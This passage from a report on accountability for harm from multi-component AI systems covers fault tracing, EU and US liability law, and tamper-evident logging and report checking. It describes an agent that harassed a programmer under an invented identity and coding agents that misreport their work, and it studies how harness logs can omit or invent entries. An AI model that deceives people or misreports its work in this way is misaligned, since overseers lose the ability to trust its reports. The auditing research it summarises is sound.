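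Random variation limits what a replacement test can show about a single case. Suppose 90% of pictures made from the rewritten prompt contain blood, compared with 30% of those made from the user's own words. The rewriter makes blood more likely, but we can't tell from these rates whether this particular picture would have contained blood without the rewriter.

Suppose that, of ten random seeds, nine produce a bloody picture with the rewrite and three produce one without it. If those three are all among the nine, six of the nine bloody pictures would have been clean without the rewrite. If one of the three is the tenth seed, seven would have been clean. The chance that the rewrite made the difference is therefore between 67% and 78%, and generating more pictures won't narrow that range. Rerunning a saved seed without the rewrite could show whether the rewrite made the difference for that picture,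 provided nothing else about the run varies.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. When agents act partly at random, several causal models can fit the observed probabilities equally well but disagree about what would have happened in one run. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) tried averaging the degrees of responsibility over many plausible versions of the randomness. They found that in some cases even unlimited computing power might not produce a good estimate.

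Replacing one component at a time can miss faults that interact. In the second version of the knight story, the blood stays in the picture if a tester replaces only the rewriter or only the image model, so the tester would clear both. The tester has to replace them together to find the fault, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. A system with ten components has 45 pairs and 1,023 possible sets of replacements, so running each set 20 times would take 20,460 runs.

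The result of a replacement test also depends on which replacement is used. A very cautious image model might leave out the blood even when the prompt includes it. Swapping it in would fix the picture, but it wouldn't show that the original image model was defective, because the rewriter should not have put blood in the prompt for a children's picture. Replacement tests are better at finding where a repair would work than at finding which component failed to do its job.

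### Faults between components

Sometimes every component works as designed and the system still fails. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected many such cases in a study of 150 incident reports, which they sorted into 23 kinds of failure in five categories:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share | A common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | An out-of-date search index |
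| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented answers based on irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | A slow tool that holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Data in a format the next component misreads |

In one incident, a company's search system used one model to convert both documents and users' questions into lists of numbers, then compared the lists to find matches. A scheduled job switched the documents to a newer model but left the questions on the old one, so the lists could no longer be compared properly. The system kept retrieving documents, most of them irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

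In a replacement test, returning the documents to the old model would fix the system, but so would moving the questions to the new one. Either model would therefore appear to be the cause, depending on which one the tester changed, although neither was faulty. It is more useful to say that the job moved the documents without also moving the questions, and that whoever set it up could have prevented this.

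In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong results that passed its automatic checks. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

These percentages don't measure failure rates for compound systems in general. Of the 150 reports, 97 came from 12 open-source projects, mostly connected with the LangChain and LlamaIndex tools. The other 53 came from a few unnamed companies. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a documented cause and either affected users or alerted staff. This excludes failures that nobody noticed or managed to explain, which are probably the hardest to trace. The categories also depend on whether the teams that wrote the original reports identified the right cause.

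Two researchers coded the incidents separately and reached an agreement of 0.84, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they measured this after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it is weak evidence that other people would sort the incidents the same way. Chen and colleagues' lower figures are more informative because they come from their labellers' first independent attempt.

At least one of the incidents can't have happened as described. The paper reports that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programs, failed an exact equality test and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. But both programming languages use a standard number format in which those two decimals are the same number, so the test would have passed. The results may have gone missing for some other reason.

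Paul and Nandy also tested remedies by inserting one fault of each kind into a system with six components. Strict checks on the format of data passing between components prevented 92% of the integration failures, but they wouldn't have caught the mismatched search models if both models produced lists of the same length. The test also covered only faults the researchers already knew how to describe, in one system they had built themselves.

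## Who must answer: arguments, statutes and rulings

Courts may have to decide who pays for a harm before anyone has established which component caused it. Suppose a company sells an app that identifies wild mushrooms from photos. A second company's classifier labels each mushroom edible or poisonous, and a third company's chat model explains the result to the customer. The classifier labels a poisonous mushroom edible. The chat model, which has received only the photo and the label, writes that the ring on the stem is typical of an edible species. The customer eats the mushroom and is hospitalized.

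The classifier is the executing model for the verdict, and the chat model is the explaining model. The explanation may still have caused much of the harm, because a customer who saw only the word "edible" might have asked somebody else before eating.

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, separates the question of who is to blame in cases like this from the question of who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. To blame someone at the classifier's maker, we would want to know what that person knew, such as whether tests had shown trouble with this species. Compensation can depend on simpler facts, such as who sold the app and whether it was unsafe. A careful company may therefore owe compensation for a defect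 it could not have noticed, and a company that hid alarming test results deserves blame even if no customer is harmed.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) similarly distinguishes blameworthy parties, who answer for a harm, from liable parties, who compensate the victim. It warns that when nobody can work out whom to blame, people treat the harm as an accident and the victim bears the loss. Strict liability is one way to avoid this, because it doesn't require proof of fault.

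The two questions are harder to separate in court. Many legal claims succeed only if the victim proves carelessness, so the victim needs the evidence about blame to get compensation. Even under strict liability, the victim usually has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

### How blame disappears or lands on the wrong person

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems suffer from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that the problem has since changed. The people Nissenbaum described mostly worked for one organisation, which might also use components made by others. Today several organisations each keep running their own part of a product as an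 online service, and data passes between them whenever someone uses the product.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises his argument that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that nobody fully controls or foresees the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning. There may then be no suitable person to hold responsible, however few people built the machine.

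One reply, which Lima and colleagues take from the ethicist Deborah Johnson, is that such gaps come from human choices and not from the technology. The mushroom app supports this reply, because anyone could have predicted that the classifier would fail on some photos, even if not on this one, and the app company chose to sell it anyway. The gap is more plausible when an agent does a kind of thing its makers had never considered.

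Blame can also fall on the person nearest the failure, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". AIhub explains that this person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash. If the app company employed someone to approve a thousand verdicts an hour, that employee would be an obvious candidate for blame.

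But sometimes the nearby human did decide, and the parties disagree about whether they did. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, that the company knew of a 90% error rate, and that it counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a clinical guide. In this report's terms, the two sides disagree about whether the algorithm or a person was the executing component.

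Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can make misplaced blame more likely. People judge each other by the reasons behind their actions, so a system that gives reasons starts to look like something that can deserve blame. An explanation can also make the person who receives it look responsible. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved a smaller loan, for example, people may think the applicant should have asked for less, even if the bank's model was faulty. Lima and colleagues add that designers could exploit both effects to deflect attention from themselves.

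This is a conceptual argument, supported by earlier experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm. The natural test would be to show people the same harmful decision with and without an explanation, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment. The argument seems to apply even more strongly to compound systems, because a reader who blames the assistant that gives the reasons may be blaming a system that doesn't contain the model that made the decision.

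In some cases there may be nobody to hold responsible. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues had compiled 20 conditions under which accountability is unachievable, drawing on published research and 27 expert interviews, and they found 17 of them in this case.

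They argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement lasts, but they accept that the arrangement can change. A rule that every agent must have a registered operator would provide someone to hold accountable, at least where somebody enforced it. They chose OpenClaw because it was a compelling illustration, so its score of 17 out of 20 isn't typical.

### The case for making the deployer answer for everything

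The simplest solution to the problem of many hands is to choose in advance one party to answer for the output. The app company is a good candidate because it selected both models, decided what the chat model would receive and took the customer's money. It is also the only one of the three companies the customer has heard of. If it must answer for everything, the customer can sue one defendant without having to find out how the app works.

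The app company is also best placed to test the two models together. The classifier's maker can measure how often the classifier is wrong, but may not know that a chat model will turn an uncertain verdict into a confident paragraph. An app company that expects to pay for such failures has a reason to look for them and to demand better terms from its suppliers.

The main objection to holding the deployer responsible is that it may lack the necessary information or control. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) makes this case about hiring, where an employer may combine a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off score. American employment law treats the employer as the party in control, but the employer typically can't inspect the algorithms, and the vendors can't see how each employer uses them.

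Components that each look fair may also discriminate when combined. US regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rough guide, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Suppose the parser passes 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90. The ranking algorithm then passes 40% of the remaining men and 34% of the remaining women, a ratio of 0.85. Both ratios are above 0.80, but together the tools select 20% of men and 15.3% of women, a ratio of 0.765, which is below the threshold.

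Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that testing a hiring system's parts separately misses the problem, that nobody can tell which part caused it, and that the employer who has the legal duty to fix it can't change the vendor's model. They cite New York City's Local Law 144, which has required employers to publish annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023 but places no duties on vendors. Vendors can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. In one study, only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, although some of the others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools.

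The paper reviews research and regulation, so it contains no new measurements of bias. It also goes too far in claiming that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. With full cooperation, an auditor could send applications through the entire chain and compare the results, as in the calculation above. The paper recommends such audits, which could detect discrimination without showing which component to repair.

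The objection is therefore stronger against blaming employers than against making them pay. An employer who cannot inspect a tool can still refuse to buy it, or insist on a contract that makes the vendor cover the cost of claims. Small employers may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract.

### Sharing responsibility along the chain

Cobbe and colleagues think responsibility should depend on what each company does. A company that trains a model controls things the deployer cannot change, while a company that only rents out storage may have no meaningful influence on the result. Holding the wrong company responsible fails the victim and leaves the company that could fix the problem with no reason to do so.

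They describe an "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies one step further away, but not the rest. The classifier's maker may rent a model from a fourth company that the app company has never heard of. The chain can also change between requests, for instance when a gate sends one question to a fallback model and the next to the usual model.

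This horizon is a good reason to share responsibility, since no company has enough information to manage every risk. It is also the biggest practical difficulty, because before anyone can divide responsibility by contribution, somebody has to reconstruct the chain and work out what each part contributed. The best methods for tracing failures still often identify the wrong step, and an injured customer is in the worst position to do this work. Cobbe and colleagues say they aren't offering concrete technical or organisational proposals.

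In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise for regulated businesses such as banks. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but its developers and integrators would also have duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. (Microsoft, a large supplier of AI services, funded the research.) They also note that a language model's explanation of its reasoning has "no necessary connection with the truth". A bank would therefore be taking a risk if it relied on such an explanation to satisfy its regulator.

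### Why model developers might have to carry more

The case for holding developers responsible starts from control. When software came on disks, the seller lost most of its control at the sale. A developer that runs its model as an online service can change, restrict or withdraw it at any time. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers reserve these powers in their contracts while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when people use the service. A small app company typically has to accept those terms.

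A developer can also prevent more harm with one repair. If a facial recognition service works poorly for some groups, every application built on it has the same problem, and deployers can do little except complain. Lima and colleagues add that designers usually have the most money to compensate victims, profit from the systems, and may keep building unsafe ones if someone else pays the compensation.

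The European Parliament debated a version of this position in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared a harmful model to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than an innovation. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

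The phone charger comparison fits some models better than others. A charger has one job, and its maker can test it for that job. The same is true of the mushroom classifier. The chat model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not have known that the mushroom app existed. Making the developer pay for every harmful use would also give app companies less reason to test their own products. The argument for holding the developer liable is much stronger where its model is faulty, or where it knew that app companies were using the model dangerously.

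These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law can let the victim claim from the deployer, give each company duties over the part it controls, and pass the final cost back to the developer of a faulty model. The EU has chosen roughly this combination for physical harm.

### What the EU's product liability law does

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even without proof of fault. Its definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud.

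The app company counts as a manufacturer because it developed the app, and it would count as one even if it had only put its name on somebody else's. It is liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to supply. The maker of a defective component is liable too, if the component made the whole product defective. For the mushroom app, this gives the following result:

| Company | When it is liable | A defence it might use |
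|---|---|---|
| App company | The app is less safe than the public is entitled to expect | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available |
| Classifier's maker | The classifier is defective and makes the app defective | The defect comes from the app's design or from the app company's instructions |
| Chat model's maker | The chat model is defective and makes the app defective | The defect comes from the app's design or from the app company's instructions |

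The chat model's maker has the best chance of avoiding liability. It could argue that the app company designed a product in which a chat model had to explain verdicts it couldn't check. It might also rely on the Directive's recitals, where the European Union explains the reasons for the rules. Under the recitals, information isn't a product, so a mistake in an e-book about mushrooms falls outside the Directive. A court could treat the false sentence about the ring as mere information, or as a sign that the software behind it is defective. The second reading seems better, since the chat model wrote the sentence for this customer as part of the app's operation, but the text doesn't settle the point.

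A notice that the app can make mistakes wouldn't by itself protect the app company. According to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals' example is a smoke alarm, but the same reasoning could apply to an output filter whose only purpose is to catch dangerous answers.

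Open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. If the app company had used a volunteer's free classifier, the company, not the volunteer, would be liable for the classifier's defects.

### How the Directive deals with missing evidence

The customer still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But once the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable way. Courts must also protect trade secrets.

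A fluent account from a chat model would be a poor substitute for this evidence. A company could use a language model to summarise its test results and logs, but the summary would be only as good as those records. An explanation the model wrote without records would provide no information about the app.

The court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a log the law requires it to keep. If the customer establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

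The most useful presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The customer then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the recitals, the customer doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its features make the proof harder. Companies can rebut all these presumptions.

A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its own disposal, which is a problem for compound systems. The app company may have both models' outputs but no test results from the classifier's maker. The recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law, so a customer who wants those results might have to sue the classifier's maker as well.

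If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them. If the hospital stay cost €30,000 in lost wages and medical bills, the customer can collect all of it from the app company, which can then try to recover some or all of it from the classifier's maker under national law. A score such as the degree of responsibility might help the companies settle that claim, but the customer doesn't have to wait for them to settle it. If the classifier's maker has gone bankrupt, the app company bears the loss.

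The companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the customer, but a contract can affect which of them pays in the end. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses.

### Harms and products outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the Directive to AI agents and concludes that a company selling one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A customer whose agent books the wrong flight, or an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of age, would have to claim under a different law.

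The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some of those claims easier when they were based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. The Product Liability Directive may be of little help in such cases, because it gives a manufacturer a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

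The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones. The European Union first published the wrong starting date and corrected it in May 2026. Under the recitals, a substantial modification counts as a new product, even if it comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. An app that went on sale in November 2026 could come under the new rules after a substantial update, and the parties may well argue about which updates are substantial.

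The Directive also depends on national laws, which the 27 member states had to adopt by December 9, 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The law firm Covington (2025), in a post updated in August 2026, lists the same three. Several parliaments planned to vote in the autumn, so the number has probably risen since.

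The national laws will differ in ways that matter for AI. For the presumption about complex products, Finland and Sweden have proposed conditions that are easier to meet than "excessive difficulties". Their proposals may conflict with the Directive. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which could be important when a model fails in a way researchers had never seen.

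### The AI Act's duties between companies

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it doesn't entitle victims to compensation. Two of its articles are relevant to chains of companies, and both concern high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for judging creditworthiness but probably not a mushroom app.

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from one company and uses another company's chat model to write letters to applicants. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the credit-scoring company, as the provider of a high-risk system, must have a written agreement with the suppliers of the system's components. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

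A company can also become the provider without having built anything, if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act because such a company would have had duties about training and testing that only the original developer could carry out. The final text partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and share information. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do in its terms of service.

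These rules may not cover the chat model that writes the bank's letters. If the credit-scoring company includes the chat model in its system, the chat model's maker is a component supplier and Article 25 requires an agreement between the two companies. If the bank adds the chat model later, only to put finished decisions into words, it is less clear that the model is part of the high-risk system. Its maker could then have no duty under Article 25 to the credit-scoring company.

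Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when such a decision significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer, here the bank, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank must answer even though other companies built both models, and it can't refer the applicant to the chat model's maker instead.

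The duties on high-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, it moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so it is doubtful that applicants for jobs or credit can rely on it before December 2, 2027.

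### Could a second model write the explanation?

Data protection law already gives people a related right, which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on in February 2025 (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit insufficient. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

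The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests.

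In this case, one company calculated the score and another refused the contract. Dun & Bradstreet, which calculated the score, had to explain it. This was possible because the same court had earlier held, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. Without that ruling, each company might have referred the customer to the other.

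The judges didn't consider explanations by a second AI model, and the ruling doesn't forbid them. A company could use a language model to explain the real procedure in plain language, which would help meet the requirement that people can understand it. But under the words "actually applied", the explanation must be close to faithful, so a plausible letter that misdescribed the calculation shouldn't be enough.

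The readable rule lists from the fairwashing experiments would fail too, because the black box had not used the procedure they described. A letter that gets the direction of an effect wrong clearly fails. A letter that reports SHAP scores correctly is harder to judge, because the scores only summarise the calculation.

The court's suggestion about different data offers a way to check a second model's explanation. If the letter states that a higher income would have changed the result, the agency can rerun its scoring model with a higher income. A language model's explanation would sometimes fail this test if it were only a guess. Agencies may not run such checks unless a regulator orders them to.

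*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) reports the criticism that explanations of this kind merely rationalise a decision after the fact. Even a perfectly faithful explanation usually comes after the decision, so the timing matters less than whether the explaining model worked from a record of the calculation or invented reasons to fit the result. The company that owes the explanation should therefore be able to show what its language model received.

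### The chatbot that Air Canada tried to disown

North American cases address the same questions under older laws. One is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which went before a tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy, on a page the answer linked to, didn't allow this.

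The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and found in February 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It held that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

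The chatbot was a simple explaining model because it described a policy that Air Canada's staff would apply. The tribunal also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the linked page. A company may thus have to answer for a wrong explanation even if the explanation links to the correct information.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision doesn't discuss who supplied it. If another company did, the airline would presumably still have had to pay Moffatt and could have tried to recover the money from the supplier. The decision is a clear example of the deployer answering for the whole system, but it is weak authority because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts.

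### Workday and the employers that use it

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can also be directly liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was repeatedly rejected. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

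Workday argued that it supplied software and made no hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday might be the employers' agent. Under US discrimination law, an employer's agent can be liable if the employer has delegated traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. The judge reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decisions instead of just applying the employers' criteria.

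In May 2025 the same court allowed the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Both rulings concerned only whether and how the case could proceed, not whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone. In the 2024 ruling, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

Under the agency theory, a company's liability depends on what its model does. A company whose model rejects applicants performs one of the employer's traditional functions, so it could be liable alongside the employer. A company whose model only writes the rejection letters probably isn't making the hiring decision, even if the letters give false reasons. An applicant who believed such a letter might sue the wrong company or not sue at all, which is another way a bad explanation can protect the party that caused the harm.

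If the theory succeeds at trial, vendors would have their own reason to look for discrimination, which would weaken Sharma and Molamohammadi's objection to employer liability. Vendor liability wouldn't solve the problem of tools that are fair separately but not together, because each vendor could still show that its own tool passed the four-fifths rule.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars the argument that Air Canada tried. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not claim in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

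The law doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. The claimant still has to prove the case, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The law therefore closes one form of the responsibility gap in court by ruling out the claim that nobody is responsible because the machine acted alone, but it leaves the problem of many hands largely unchanged.

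If the mushroom case came before a California court, none of the three companies could blame the AI itself, but each could blame the other two. The app company might point to the classifier's wrong answer. The classifier's maker might reply that the classifier had reported only 55% confidence, that the app company chose not to pass this figure on, and that the chat model then falsely reassured the customer. The jury would need to know what the classifier had reported and what the chat model had received, and it couldn't learn either from the explanation the customer read.

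## Ways to check an account against what ran

The mushroom app's software could easily record the classifier's confidence and the chat model's input. It is harder to show afterwards that the record is complete and unaltered, and that the model listed in it is the one that ran.

### Logs that link each step to the one before it

A chronological list of calls becomes hard to follow once several components run at once. In a linked log, each entry records its own identifier, the identifier of the entry that led to it, and the component's input, output and exact version. In the mushroom case, an investigator could start from the sentence about the ring on the stem and follow the links back. The chat model's entry would contain "edible" with no number and the classifier's entry would contain "edible, 55%", so the investigator would know that the app's own software dropped the figure between them.

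*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry for a single tool call that includes the current plan, the permission the agent used and the version of the policy that allowed the call. An investigator could then look up which calls used a certain permission after the plan changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the chain of delegation at the time of the call. It identifies the links between entries as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale.

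A complete linked log shows what information reached each component and in what order. Every company in the chain has to cooperate to produce one, because the entries a supervisor needs may belong to somebody else, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out. Disclosure duties don't help if the software never recorded the entry.

Logging can also compromise privacy, because a log detailed enough to investigate a medical agent's mistake may contain intimate facts about the patient. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving different people access to different layers of the log. They would judge this design by whether patients, regulators and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing unrelated personal data.

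Logs can also have gaps that no reader would notice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the software that runs an agent's tool calls and writes its log). SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three together, it refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the refusal. Refused replies were missing from the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

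### Signed receipts and second records

A signed receipt makes it hard for a model to invent a tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools issues a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes it. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the language model can't access. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the model's sentence.

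Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. The system caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The 91% figure looks too high, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their separate detection rates average 87%. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

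Basu writes that a receipt's signature protects the number of results, but the printed formula for the signature leaves that number out. Anyone able to edit the stored receipts could change a count of three to five without invalidating the signature. An auditor could detect the change only by recounting the results in the original output, if someone had kept it. Signing every field would fix the problem.

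The type of signature also limits who can use the receipts. Basu's system uses the same key to sign a receipt and to check it, so anyone who can check receipts can also forge them. That works for a company checking its own model but not for a customer who distrusts the company. Public-key signatures would suit the customer better because they let outsiders check a receipt without being able to create one. With either type, a valid receipt shows what the tool returned, but the tool could still have been wrong.

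Developers can protect a whole log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a later change to any entry becomes obvious. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes adding signed receipts to a tamper-proof log of this general kind. But a hash chain can't expose an entry that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others, and the harness's hash chain passed verification every time.

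A review of 16 agent frameworks found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them (the harness). The proposed remedy is a second record that the harness doesn't control. One program copies everything that passes between the harness and the model, and another logs each process that starts and each file that changes. A script then compares this record with the harness's own to find what the harness left out and what it added.

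| Who or what checked the record | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Script with the second record | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The script's figures come from a different set of runs, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is very large. The people and models had only the harness's record, so they had nothing to compare it with. The script also found tool calls that SWE-agent itself had dropped in 15 of the 84 unaltered records.

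The method took about 230 lines of code plus a short set of rules for each log format. The second record needs to be only slightly larger than the original, though Dai and colleagues' version took up 2.8 times as much space because it kept every rewrite of some files. The company running the agent has to cooperate by blocking every route to the model except the one that makes the copy.

If that company falsifies both records, an auditor needs a copy from someone else. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the second record exactly. A tool's final output is still a weak point because it never goes back to the model. For that output, the second record contains only a code for whether the program succeeded.

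### Checking claims before the user reads them

If the log is trustworthy, software can check a report claim by claim before anyone receives it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, so a reader can trace a sentence to its evidence. The paper demonstrates this with examples from coding and data analysis.

Claims about results are harder to check than claims about actions. Checking "I edited the parser" only requires finding a matching edit in the log, but checking "the bug is fixed" requires finding a test that ran after the edit. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from coding agents' reports were about results. The two researchers suggest that the interface should mark any claimed result that no action in the log verifies.

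Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra. It receives the full report and the records up to that point, and checks for the types of false claim the researchers had found in earlier reports. They compared it with the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 real reports.

| Checker | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
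|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this, but the simpler checker didn't. FaithDetector also wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file was absent before the command and the installation succeeded, but FaithDetector required a separate check that the file existed.

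The 90.9% figure depends on how common unfaithful claims are. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful and that FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If only one claim in 50 were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, more than half of its alarms would be false, and developers might start ignoring alarms.

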